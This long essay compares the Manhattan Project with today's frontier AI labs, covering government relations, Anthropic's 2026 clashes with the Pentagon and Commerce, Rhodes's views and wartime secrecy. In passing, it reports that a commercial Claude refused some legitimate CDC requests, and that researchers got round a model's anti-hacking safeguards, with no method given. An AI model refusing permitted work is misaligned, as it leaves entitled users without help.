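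The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, which are a large part of why people want to build it. It also ignores when others would build it. A physicist in 1942 could reasonably have put *p* above 80 percent if he asked whether some country would ever build a bomb, but the chance that anyone else would have one by 1945 was close to zero. Which question he should have asked depends on whether a later bomb would have been less dangerous. Belfield thought it might have been, because Stalin died in March 1953 and international control might have had a better chance after that. If waiting would have cut the others' risk in the example from 25 to 21 percent, the careful lab would need to be about 95 percent sure that they would build it anyway.

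## The state as partner, owner or danger

The physicists who wanted to build a bomb before Germany did could not do it alone, so they went to their governments. What happened to them supports three lessons for people at AI labs: they should warn the government early because it is slow, expect it to take over the work, and expect it to ignore or punish advisers it dislikes. A reader of Rhodes's history could therefore come away wanting either to contact the government or to avoid it.

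### The letter and the $6,000

Szilard drafted the letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, that Einstein signed. Einstein asked for less than the letter's reputation suggests, and did not request a government laboratory or factory. He proposed that the president choose a trusted person, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep in touch with the physicists and look after the supply of uranium ore. If the experiments needed money, this person could raise it from private donors.

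Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House on 11 October, after war had begun in Europe. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's bureau of standards, and it met ten days later. By Szilard's account, an Army colonel told the physicists that morale wins wars, not weapons. When Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, replied that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be smaller, the colonel said they would get their money.

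In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner recounts that Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in government funding for atomic research, about $135,000 in today's money. The programme moved slowly under Lyman Briggs until after Mark Oliphant's visit in 1941. By the end of the war, it had spent more than 300,000 times that initial sum.

Hard numbers and a powerful ally seem to have mattered more in persuading the US government to act than an early approach did, though the usual moral is that scientists should go to the government early. Szilard went about as early as anyone could, some seven months after news of fission reached America, and gained very little. The government acted in 1941 because the British had produced a report with quantities, costs and a date, and because Vannevar Bush, whom the president trusted, took up the case.

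Anthropic's dealings with officials fit this version of the lesson fairly well. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that the company tests how useful each new model would be in biological, chemical, radiological and computer attacks, then shares the results with national security officials. He explained that Anthropic knows what the model can do, while officials know what terrorists and hostile states can already do without it. He also asked for help against industrial spies and said he supported using the models for national defence with the right limits. He did not mention Szilard or the bomb, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

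Amodei also had a much easier audience than Szilard. In 1939 an army colonel told Szilard and his colleagues that morale, not weapons, won wars. American intelligence and defence agencies were using Claude by 2024.

### The Army and "The Project"

When the Army took over the bomb project in 1942, Groves wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to become officers. Oppenheimer was willing and went for his medical examination. But Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, objected to working in a military laboratory, and Groves let Los Alamos stay civilian.

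The scientists could win that argument because the Army still needed them to design a bomb. By the summer of 1945 they could advise, protest and sign petitions about its use, but Stimson and the president made the decisions and did not need the scientists' approval to use a finished bomb.

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge of AI in a similar way. According to the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. In his essays, published that June, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He thought it insane to suppose that the government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and wrote, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs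 by letting Uber just improvise."

He argues that if superintelligence can overturn the military balance between countries within a few years, whoever commands it holds something like a nuclear arsenal, and no chief executive or charity board should have that. He thinks courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for two centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested." He also argues that private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and that competing companies will not slow down to solve a safety problem, while a single project with a clear lead could.

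*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* overstates this by describing it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not involve literal nationalisation. He imagined something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud computing companies and the government, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily. He insisted that he was mainly describing what would happen, though his chapter argues at length that it should happen.

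Of the current and former lab employees who have written about government and AI, Aschenbrenner reasons most plainly from the history of the bomb. He had certainly read Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The security chapter of *Situational Awareness* opens with a passage from it about physicists arguing with Bohr over whether to keep fission secret. The chapter on the government project opens with a sentence by Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, on how bombs and power plants grew out of a conversation at a laboratory bench.

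Some of his history is shaky. He writes that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The date and the word "inevitable" sound like Chadwick's memory of his own private realisation that spring, and the British committee on the bomb did not deliver its report until the summer. He recommends the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for an alliance of democracies. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. The Americans cut the British off three years later, when the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets. He doesn't mention this, though it would matter to a British AI company thinking of joining his coalition.

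Aschenbrenner also puts faith in the chain of command, but the constitutional checks he relies on were mostly absent from the Manhattan Project, which he wants to copy. He admits in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president did not know about it. Truman learned the details only after he became president, less than four months before Hiroshima. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AI project, which would be an improvement.

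Aschenbrenner ends the chapter by presenting Oppenheimer and Groves as models for whoever will run the project, and signs off to his colleagues, "See you in the desert, friends." He doesn't mention that the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, nine years after the Trinity test.

### Bohr and Oppenheimer as advisers

Bohr had the best access of any scientist who wanted to limit the bomb. He thought the Soviet Union's allies should tell it about the bomb before the weapon was ready, because keeping it secret would destroy trust and start an arms race. He met Churchill in London in May 1944, but it went badly. When Bohr asked at the end whether he could write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured, as long as the letter was not about politics.

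Roosevelt was much friendlier. He talked with Bohr for more than an hour that August and, by Bohr's account, agreed that someone should approach Stalin. But three weeks later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, he and Churchill signed a note rejecting the idea. It also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians." Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr ought to be confined. British and American officials vouched for Bohr, and he was not confined.

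Soviet spies had already told Stalin a good deal about the bomb, so the secrecy Churchill was protecting was partly imaginary. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have responded to an offer. But Bohr had followed all the advice about going to governments early. He was famous, discreet and about a year ahead of events, and he talked to both Churchill and Roosevelt in person, but he still came under suspicion.

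Oppenheimer's case came later and did more damage. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it. In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets, and the commission drew up charges, mostly about his communist friends in the 1930s and 1940s but also about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly but asked for a hearing.

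The hearing took place behind closed doors in April and May 1954. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Edward Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in "hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more." The three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners then voted four to one against restoring it, a day or so before the clearance was due to expire. In 2022, fifty-five years after Oppenheimer's death, the Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

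Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had told security officers an invented story about an approach from a friend on behalf of the Soviet Union. A board might reasonably worry about that, but the officials who built the case against him had known about the lie for years. They acted on it once he had become a powerful opponent of a weapon they wanted.

Rhodes's history covers Bohr's diplomacy in detail but includes little about Oppenheimer's security hearing, which readers are more likely to know from *American Prometheus* or Nolan's film. No one at a frontier lab seems to have publicly cited either story as a reason to keep away from Washington. Amodei came closest when he called Oppenheimer "a failure case", without explanation.

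### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dealings with the government went wrong in 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

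That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a person deciding, and on the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible.

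On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and no supplier would hold a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might spy on or sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling firms to supply what the country needs, to take Claude without the restrictions.

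Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to its demand. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

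Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly in its favour. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract even after the ban.

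A month later the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. His colleague Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had treated the same opacity as a reason not to single out Anthropic, since every company's models share it.

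Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the Pentagon's best argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), and it does not depend on anyone's motives. He says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure of what they have bought. He has a point about uncertainty. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon existed only in a contract, which the Pentagon was free not to sign. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

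On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now one designation stands, while Lin's ruling strikes down the other and blocks the wider bans.

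Anthropic's dispute with the government resembles Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing. In both cases the government had relied on an expert for years, fell out with that expert over a weapon, and argued about trust rather than any proven betrayal. But Oppenheimer was one man at a closed hearing and never got his clearance back, while Anthropic could go to court, win half its case and keep selling to everyone else.

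### The order of 12 June

A second clash came while both cases were still open. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs it from the accounts of more than half a dozen people involved. Anthropic had coordinated its limited April release of Mythos with American security agencies. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round the safeguards and told the company.

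Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, whom he spoke to the same day, 11 June. On the 12th the government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbade the company by letter to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without permission. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Since the company could not check its users' nationality, it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

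Sachs's warning to the president in 1939 led to a committee and, eventually, $6,000, while Jassy's led to a ban in about a day. Jassy may not have wanted a ban, since he had told Bessent that the models of every leading lab worried him. The same rule would have caused difficulty in 1942, when Fermi, who built the first reactor, was still an Italian citizen.

Anthropic protested that the flaw was narrow and that the same standard would stop nearly all new models. Officials had other grievances. According to The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic had added about fifty organisations to the 111 that the government had approved for Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. So the government had some cause for concern,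 but a ninety-minute deadline was a poor way to deal with it.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that both models came back on 1 July. It argues that the government now licenses the most capable models in practice while denying that it does so.

### Who saw the bomb in these events

Very few people at the labs seem to have discussed either dispute in terms of the bomb. The emails and statements by Amodei that Judge Lin quotes are about reliability, surveillance and the company's values. His preferred nuclear comparison for autonomous weapons is the comedy *Dr. Strangelove*. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that letting AI fire nuclear weapons without a human in the loop was the film's plot, and he brought up the film again with Emily Chang in 2026.

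Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group that included Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Rhodes three years earlier, filed another brief supporting the company. These briefs are signs that people in the industry fear a government that punishes its critics, but they could have that fear without having read about Oppenheimer.

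Amodei came closest to a historical argument in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, which Chang filmed some weeks before the June order. According to a published summary, he said that governments had developed earlier technologies of this importance, while the private sector developed AI with little government involvement. He concluded that both the companies and the government now need checks, and he called for compulsory testing and audits before release. He also criticised people who had opposed any regulation and then, once they became frightened of the models, wanted to nationalise the companies.

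His history is right about the bomb but less so in general, since the Wright brothers paid for the first aeroplane themselves. His conclusion still follows, because a government needs someone to answer to whether it owns a technology or can ban it at ninety minutes' notice. In 1946 Congress created a civilian commission as a check on the Army. Eight years later that commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance, so a new institution does not guarantee good treatment.

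### Contractors and customers

The comparison with the bomb is weakest on money. The American state paid for the bomb from near the start, apart from university budgets and $2,000 that Szilard borrowed, and was its only customer. The companies in the Manhattan Project were contractors, and DuPont took a profit of one dollar for building the plutonium factory. The Atomic Heritage Foundation (2017) nevertheless calls the project an enormous collaboration between government, industry and science.

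Anthropic does not depend on the Pentagon in that way. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion that investors put into the company in a single round in 2026. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. The designation was far more serious because it threatened the company's other business, and Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars.

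AI also has far more users than the bomb. By Anthropic's count, the June order recalled a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, whereas the only people who experienced an atomic bomb in use were its victims and the crews who dropped it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on LessWrong, uses this difference to argue against Aschenbrenner. If AI is "intelligence on tap", an ingredient in thousands of products, a government can keep its military applications secret without controlling the whole industry that supplies it, as with most military technologies other than the bomb. This is a good argument against a takeover, but it is less reassuring about interference, since Lutnick's letter cut off access to the product in an evening.

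Aschenbrenner's forecast has come half true so far. He predicted that around 2026 or 2027 a demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, would alarm Washington and bring in the security agencies. Mythos and the June order fit that well. But he expected the agencies to arrive as partners who would protect the labs from spies and merge them into one project. At the end of 2026 the labs were still rivals, and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and was in court against the department he thought would help run the project. He expected the project in 2027 or 2028, so that part could still come true.

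## Richard Rhodes's own lesson and other readings of the same history

Rhodes is sceptical of calls for a new Manhattan Project. When Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2023 whether the phrase made sense for other problems, he said people had used it for years about cancer and much else, but most problems are nothing like the bomb. He explained that the basic science of the bomb was already known, which left "a vast engineering program" that the government ran in secret. He also pointed out that nobody was building it as a start-up with an investor's money.

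### What Rhodes has said about AI

Rhodes learned during that interview that AI researchers were fans of his book. He first responded that he and Patel must talk later about unintended consequences, which he thought might be the title of his next book. When they returned to AI more than an hour and a half later, he said there wasn't much question that it would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy." He wanted laws around it, which governments had tried for nuclear weapons with "some success." He added, "But people have no idea what's coming, do they?"

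He sounded calmer in his other long interview that year. When Joseph Walker asked him where the comparison between AI and the bomb held, Rhodes likened the fear of AI to earlier panics over novels, which people thought would corrupt young women, and later over films, comic books, television and video games. He expected this panic to settle down, as the others more or less had. But he also foresaw a world in which people could no longer tell lies from truth, and thought it would be hard to live in. He made fun of AI executives who ask senators for regulation: "But by the way, don't make me shut down. I'm getting rich here."

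The only account of what Rhodes told Anthropic's book club in late 2025 comes from his later conversation with Weinberg of The Information. He said he was always struck by "the moral panic side" of new technologies, the sense that this one would destroy the world, and that "It's come up every time." When the British began burning coal in the seventeenth century, preachers called it the "devil's excrement". The motor car set off protests too. In his view every technology has a dark side and a bright side, "and we slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls" until it becomes a human artifact. He also told Weinberg he was writing a novel about robots who take over the world and leave only a group of children, which is a comedy because the robots are stupid.

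The talk of moral panic was therefore not new in 2025. In the later remarks, Rhodes did not repeat the comparison with nuclear weapons or the warning that nobody knows what is coming. He may have changed his mind, but the evidence is a few sentences from each occasion, and in 2023 he was answering Patel, who had just listed several resemblances between AI and the bomb. He also ended the 2023 interview by saying that the telephone and television had turned out well but had a dark side, which is close to what he told Weinberg. He may have grown a little calmer or thought a worried audience needed calming.

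### Coal, cars and the bomb

Coal is an odd choice for a reassuring example. The preachers were wrong to link it to the devil, but coal smoke killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, and Parliament passed its Clean Air Act only in 1956, some three centuries after their sermons. Burning coal also warms the planet, a problem Rhodes takes very seriously. The car fits his account better. Governments gradually introduced driving tests, traffic lights and seat belts. Crashes still kill more than a million people a year, but only a few at a time, so people could learn from each one.

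The bomb is the hardest case for Rhodes. The people who said in 1945 that it could destroy civilisation were right, and Rhodes agrees. His "every time" therefore includes at least one sound fear.

He has a decent case that controls on nuclear weapons have worked. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and there are nine today. Swedish scientists told Rhodes they had once planned small bombs to slow down Russian tanks, but saw little point after the Soviet Union developed hydrogen bombs, two of which could have destroyed Sweden. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered countries help with nuclear energy if they gave up the weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads at its peak to about 12,500 in 2023. (Rhodes told Patel that 30,000 to 40,000 were left, so things had gone better than he thought.)

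But Rhodes doesn't think controls explain why there has been no nuclear war. Walker asked him whether the many near misses meant that the world had been lucky, or that nuclear weapons are hard to set off by mistake. "I'm afraid the answer that I found is dumb luck," Rhodes said. He counted about thirteen occasions in the Cold War when luck, or an officer willing to risk his career, prevented a nuclear exchange. By his account, American ships dropped depth charges during the Cuban missile crisis to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Two of the three officers in charge wanted to fire their nuclear torpedoes, but the third refused.

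He also credits deterrence, the fear of nuclear retaliation, with most of the fall in deaths from war, though he acknowledges that some historians disagree. By his figures, those deaths peaked at about 15 million in 1943 and have run at one or two million a year since 1945. He doesn't consider deterrence safe, because he thinks any machine fails sooner or later. When Patel asked for the odds that someone would use a nuclear weapon in anger in the next fifty years, Rhodes said they were probably higher than 10 percent.

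That number matters because the adjustment Rhodes describes is slow. He relies on the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti, who found that a new energy source takes about fifty years to reach a tenth of the market and another fifty to reach half. A 10 percent risk in each half-century comes to 19 percent over the century, and Rhodes gave 10 percent as a minimum.

Rhodes does not think the job is finished either, because he wants to abolish the weapons. His plan is to "walk them back". Every nuclear power would take the warheads off its missiles and store them next door, then twenty miles away, then further, with inspectors everywhere, until launching an attack took six months instead of half an hour. Countries would still know how to build bombs, and he thinks that knowledge would be enough to deter a major war. The idea is attractive, but no nuclear power has adopted it in the eighty years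 since Hiroshima.

Rhodes's summary for Anthropic is therefore more comforting than his own work on nuclear weapons. The summary describes what societies do with a dangerous technology if they survive long enough. No historian can list the technologies that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to write about them, so a long record of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Whether there is time

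Nobody at Anthropic seems to have answered Rhodes in public, but its staff would probably reply that society may not be ready in time. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it was "deeply unclear" whether society's systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power that AI is about to give them. Those systems are the legal and cultural controls that Rhodes counts on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, while one signatory of the July letter said colleagues were debating a range of two to four years for AI to advance itself beyond human control. If that range is right, a process that takes decades would come too late.

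Rhodes's own explanation of why technologies spread slowly also supports the labs' case. Electric cars needed charging stations, and the owners of coal mines fight anything that would make their mines worthless. AI models needed far less new infrastructure, since people could use them on phones and computers they already owned. Even the bomb, which required new factories, arrived less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

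The weak point in this reply is that the two to four years is a forecast by the people whose alarm is in question. Rhodes can fairly say that earlier generations also believed their technology was the exception, and his list of false alarms is a reason to start out doubtful. But the list doesn't address whether researchers can control the goals of a superintelligence, and Rhodes doesn't seem to have discussed that argument publicly. The staff have the stronger argument on timing, but Rhodes has given them a reason to check whether they are right about the danger.

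*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues against treating AI as a sudden catastrophe. It warns that equating AI's threats with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" of the arms race. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Nuclear winter is slower than the attack itself but hardly milder. Rhodes described to Patel a simulated war in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs. Some 20 million people died at once, and up to two billion starved over the following years.

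### The end of the book and the sequels

Readers who work on policy have good reason to spend more time on the later pages of Rhodes's history, where scientists and officials begin to work out what the bomb means for relations between countries, and then to read the sequels. Lab staff already know how to make discoveries, which is what the early chapters are about, but they have much less experience of negotiating with governments.

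Some journalists took this view early. In *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (McCarty Carino, 2023), the reporter Dylan Matthews said one lesson of the 1940s was the need for what Oppenheimer called candor and Bohr called open science.

Early in 1946 a State Department committee that included Oppenheimer proposed what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Oppenheimer taught the committee's engineers and industrialists the physics in a couple of weeks. As Rhodes explained the plan to Patel, inspectors would be free to go anywhere at any time. If they caught a country starting on a bomb, the others would have perhaps six months or a year to try diplomacy, then conventional war, and finally to build bombs of their own. Baruch asked Oppenheimer what army would stop a country that cheated, and revised the plan before presenting it.

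Patel thought Baruch had a point, because a country that cheated might finish its bomb while the others were still talking. Rhodes replied that all countries would start equally far from a bomb. He conceded that the plan would not have worked in 1946, when nobody had the necessary surveillance, but he thinks it could now. The people who signed the July letter could learn more from this exchange than from the story of Szilard at the traffic light, because they want an international way to pace AI and would face the same problem of catching a cheat in time.

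The sequels also explain why the superpowers built so many bombs. After the war, Rhodes told Walker, only the Air Force was allowed to have nuclear weapons. It realised that whoever chose the targets decided how many bombs the country needed, and therefore how many bombers and how much money. By the early 1950s it had 47 percent of the defence budget, and the Navy and the Army then decided that they needed nuclear weapons too. Soviet factories, including those that made warheads, aimed to beat their targets by 20 percent. Each side did fear the other, but much of the arms race came from inside each country. A lab employee who has read only about the race with Hitler could easily miss this.

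*Arsenals of Folly* (2007), a later volume, describes how Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed at Reykjavik in 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The talks failed over whether the United States could test its planned missile defences outside the laboratory. By Rhodes's account, an adviser, Richard Perle, told Reagan that Congress would stop paying for the defences if he gave way, and Reagan refused the deal. Rhodes nevertheless sees the meeting as the beginning of the end of the Cold War. He told Walker he was always fascinated by how few people it can take to turn everything around. That remark fits poorly with his picture of society slowly taming one technology after another.

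Benjamin Wilson of Harvard is harder on the experts in *Strange Stability*, a recent history of the same decades reviewed by Matias (2026). Wilson describes Cold War scientists who advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while they worked for weapons makers in private. Matias found so many parallels with AI in 2026 that he made a bingo card of them. The comparison is only partly fair to the labs, since hundreds of their employees signed the July letter openly and everyone knows who pays them. But Wilson's experts gained money and power from the weapons they wanted to limit, and people who warn about AI while holding shares in an AI company likewise gain from AI.

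### Gibbons's case against the analogy

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She shows how common they have become in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and a few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

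She examines three parts of the analogy: who has the authority to decide, how safety works, and the idea of a Manhattan Project. On authority, she finds a useful similarity and an important difference. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and she sees similar worries about AI executives.

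The difference is that a nuclear weapon kills when someone in authority launches it, whereas a released model causes harm later, when other people use it to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful general capability to the public. Guarding a few weapons and the people who can launch them is a different task from watching what millions of users do. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but it can't undo what people have already done with it.

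Gibbons wants to create "space and time" for the American government to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a programme "dedicated to racing" would leave less of both. Her criticism applies better to officials who borrow the Manhattan Project's name than to people who have read Rhodes closely. His readers know that the physicists were racing a German bomb programme that hardly existed, and that the work continued after the Allies found this out. History provides few better arguments against a crash programme, and Rhodes told Patel that the Manhattan Project was a poor model for other problems.

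### The people in the background

Rhodes told Patel that 600,000 people worked on the bomb. The peak workforce was about 130,000, so most of them must have come and gone. Among them were women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who watched dials and kept a needle between two marks. They were separating uranium-235, but nobody told them. Lab employees who read the book are more likely to see themselves in Szilard than in these women, though AI has its own hidden workforce. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* describes Kenyan contractors who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

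A story about physicists also gives little space to the people whom the bomb harmed before and after the war's end. Congolese miners dug most of the project's uranium ore. Nobody warned the New Mexico families living downwind of the Trinity test, and Congress did not include them in its compensation scheme until 2025. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Much of this happened after Rhodes's main narrative ends, but a reader looking for lessons about responsibility would want to know about it.

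Oppenheimer encouraged people to see the bomb as a drama about scientists. An essay in Fortune (2023) argues that he was "scripting his own tragic role" when he said, two years after the attacks, that "the physicists have known sin". The remark makes the destruction of two cities about the physicists' conscience. Lab staff who compare themselves to Oppenheimer risk doing something similar, because the comparison focuses on their own conscience when everyone else also has a stake in the outcome. Weinberg thinks Anthropic owes much of its success to employees who deeply believe they are important historical actors.

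Rhodes deserves less of this criticism than his readers do. *Book Review*, a reader's account of his history, calls it several books in one, covering scientific discovery, a huge military and industrial undertaking, and political decisions in wartime. Rhodes himself brought up the Oak Ridge dials in his conversation with Patel. Rabi, who had praised the book highly, once said that the bomb "treated humans as matter", and Rhodes's chapter on the bombings includes survivors' accounts in an attempt to treat the victims as people again.

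## Secrecy inside the labs

Secrecy is the only habit that the head of a lab has publicly traced to reading about the bomb. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Patel asked Amodei which Manhattan Project scientist had acted most ethically. Amodei said he was a fan of Szilard, who had worked things out early, kept them secret and given his patent to the British Admiralty. He said that after reading "that book", he had shown his memo about a "big blob of compute", an early case for scaling, to only a few people, and other documents to almost no one. "I was a bit inspired by this," he said, but added that he and his colleagues might just have "delusions of grandeur". He did not name the book, but he recommended Rhodes's history to Ezra Klein the following year.

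Szilard's efforts at secrecy went well beyond the patent, and they worked less well than Amodei's summary implies.

### Szilard's campaign

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the story from interviews and the physicists' letters. In 1935, Szilard proposed that results in the dangerous area should go only to nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and it was unworkable by the methods he then had in mind. They also suspected that he was taking out patents to make money.

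When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard raised the possibility of a chain reaction with Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

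On 2 February Szilard wrote a strangely weak letter to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the fission research in Paris. He explained that he might send a cable in a few weeks, and that he was writing so that Joliot-Curie would understand it if it came. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, describing his own work on fission without mentioning secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

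Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia. A few days after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Teller urged Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers. Fermi hated the idea but said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority, so he asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing them. When he saw the French article, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

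For about two weeks the campaign went well. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support from Britain, and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Even Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from the military.

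Joliot-Curie refused. His last cable, in early April, read "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW REGARDS JOLIOT." He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs. His team also needed to publish first to get money for that work. As far as the French knew, the pact was the idea of two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr, but neither had written to them.

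On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and Harteck's letter to the Reich War Ministry is dated 24 April. Weart writes that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously". "Within an inch" seems generous, since the plan needed every capable laboratory to keep quiet and one refusal was enough to defeat it.

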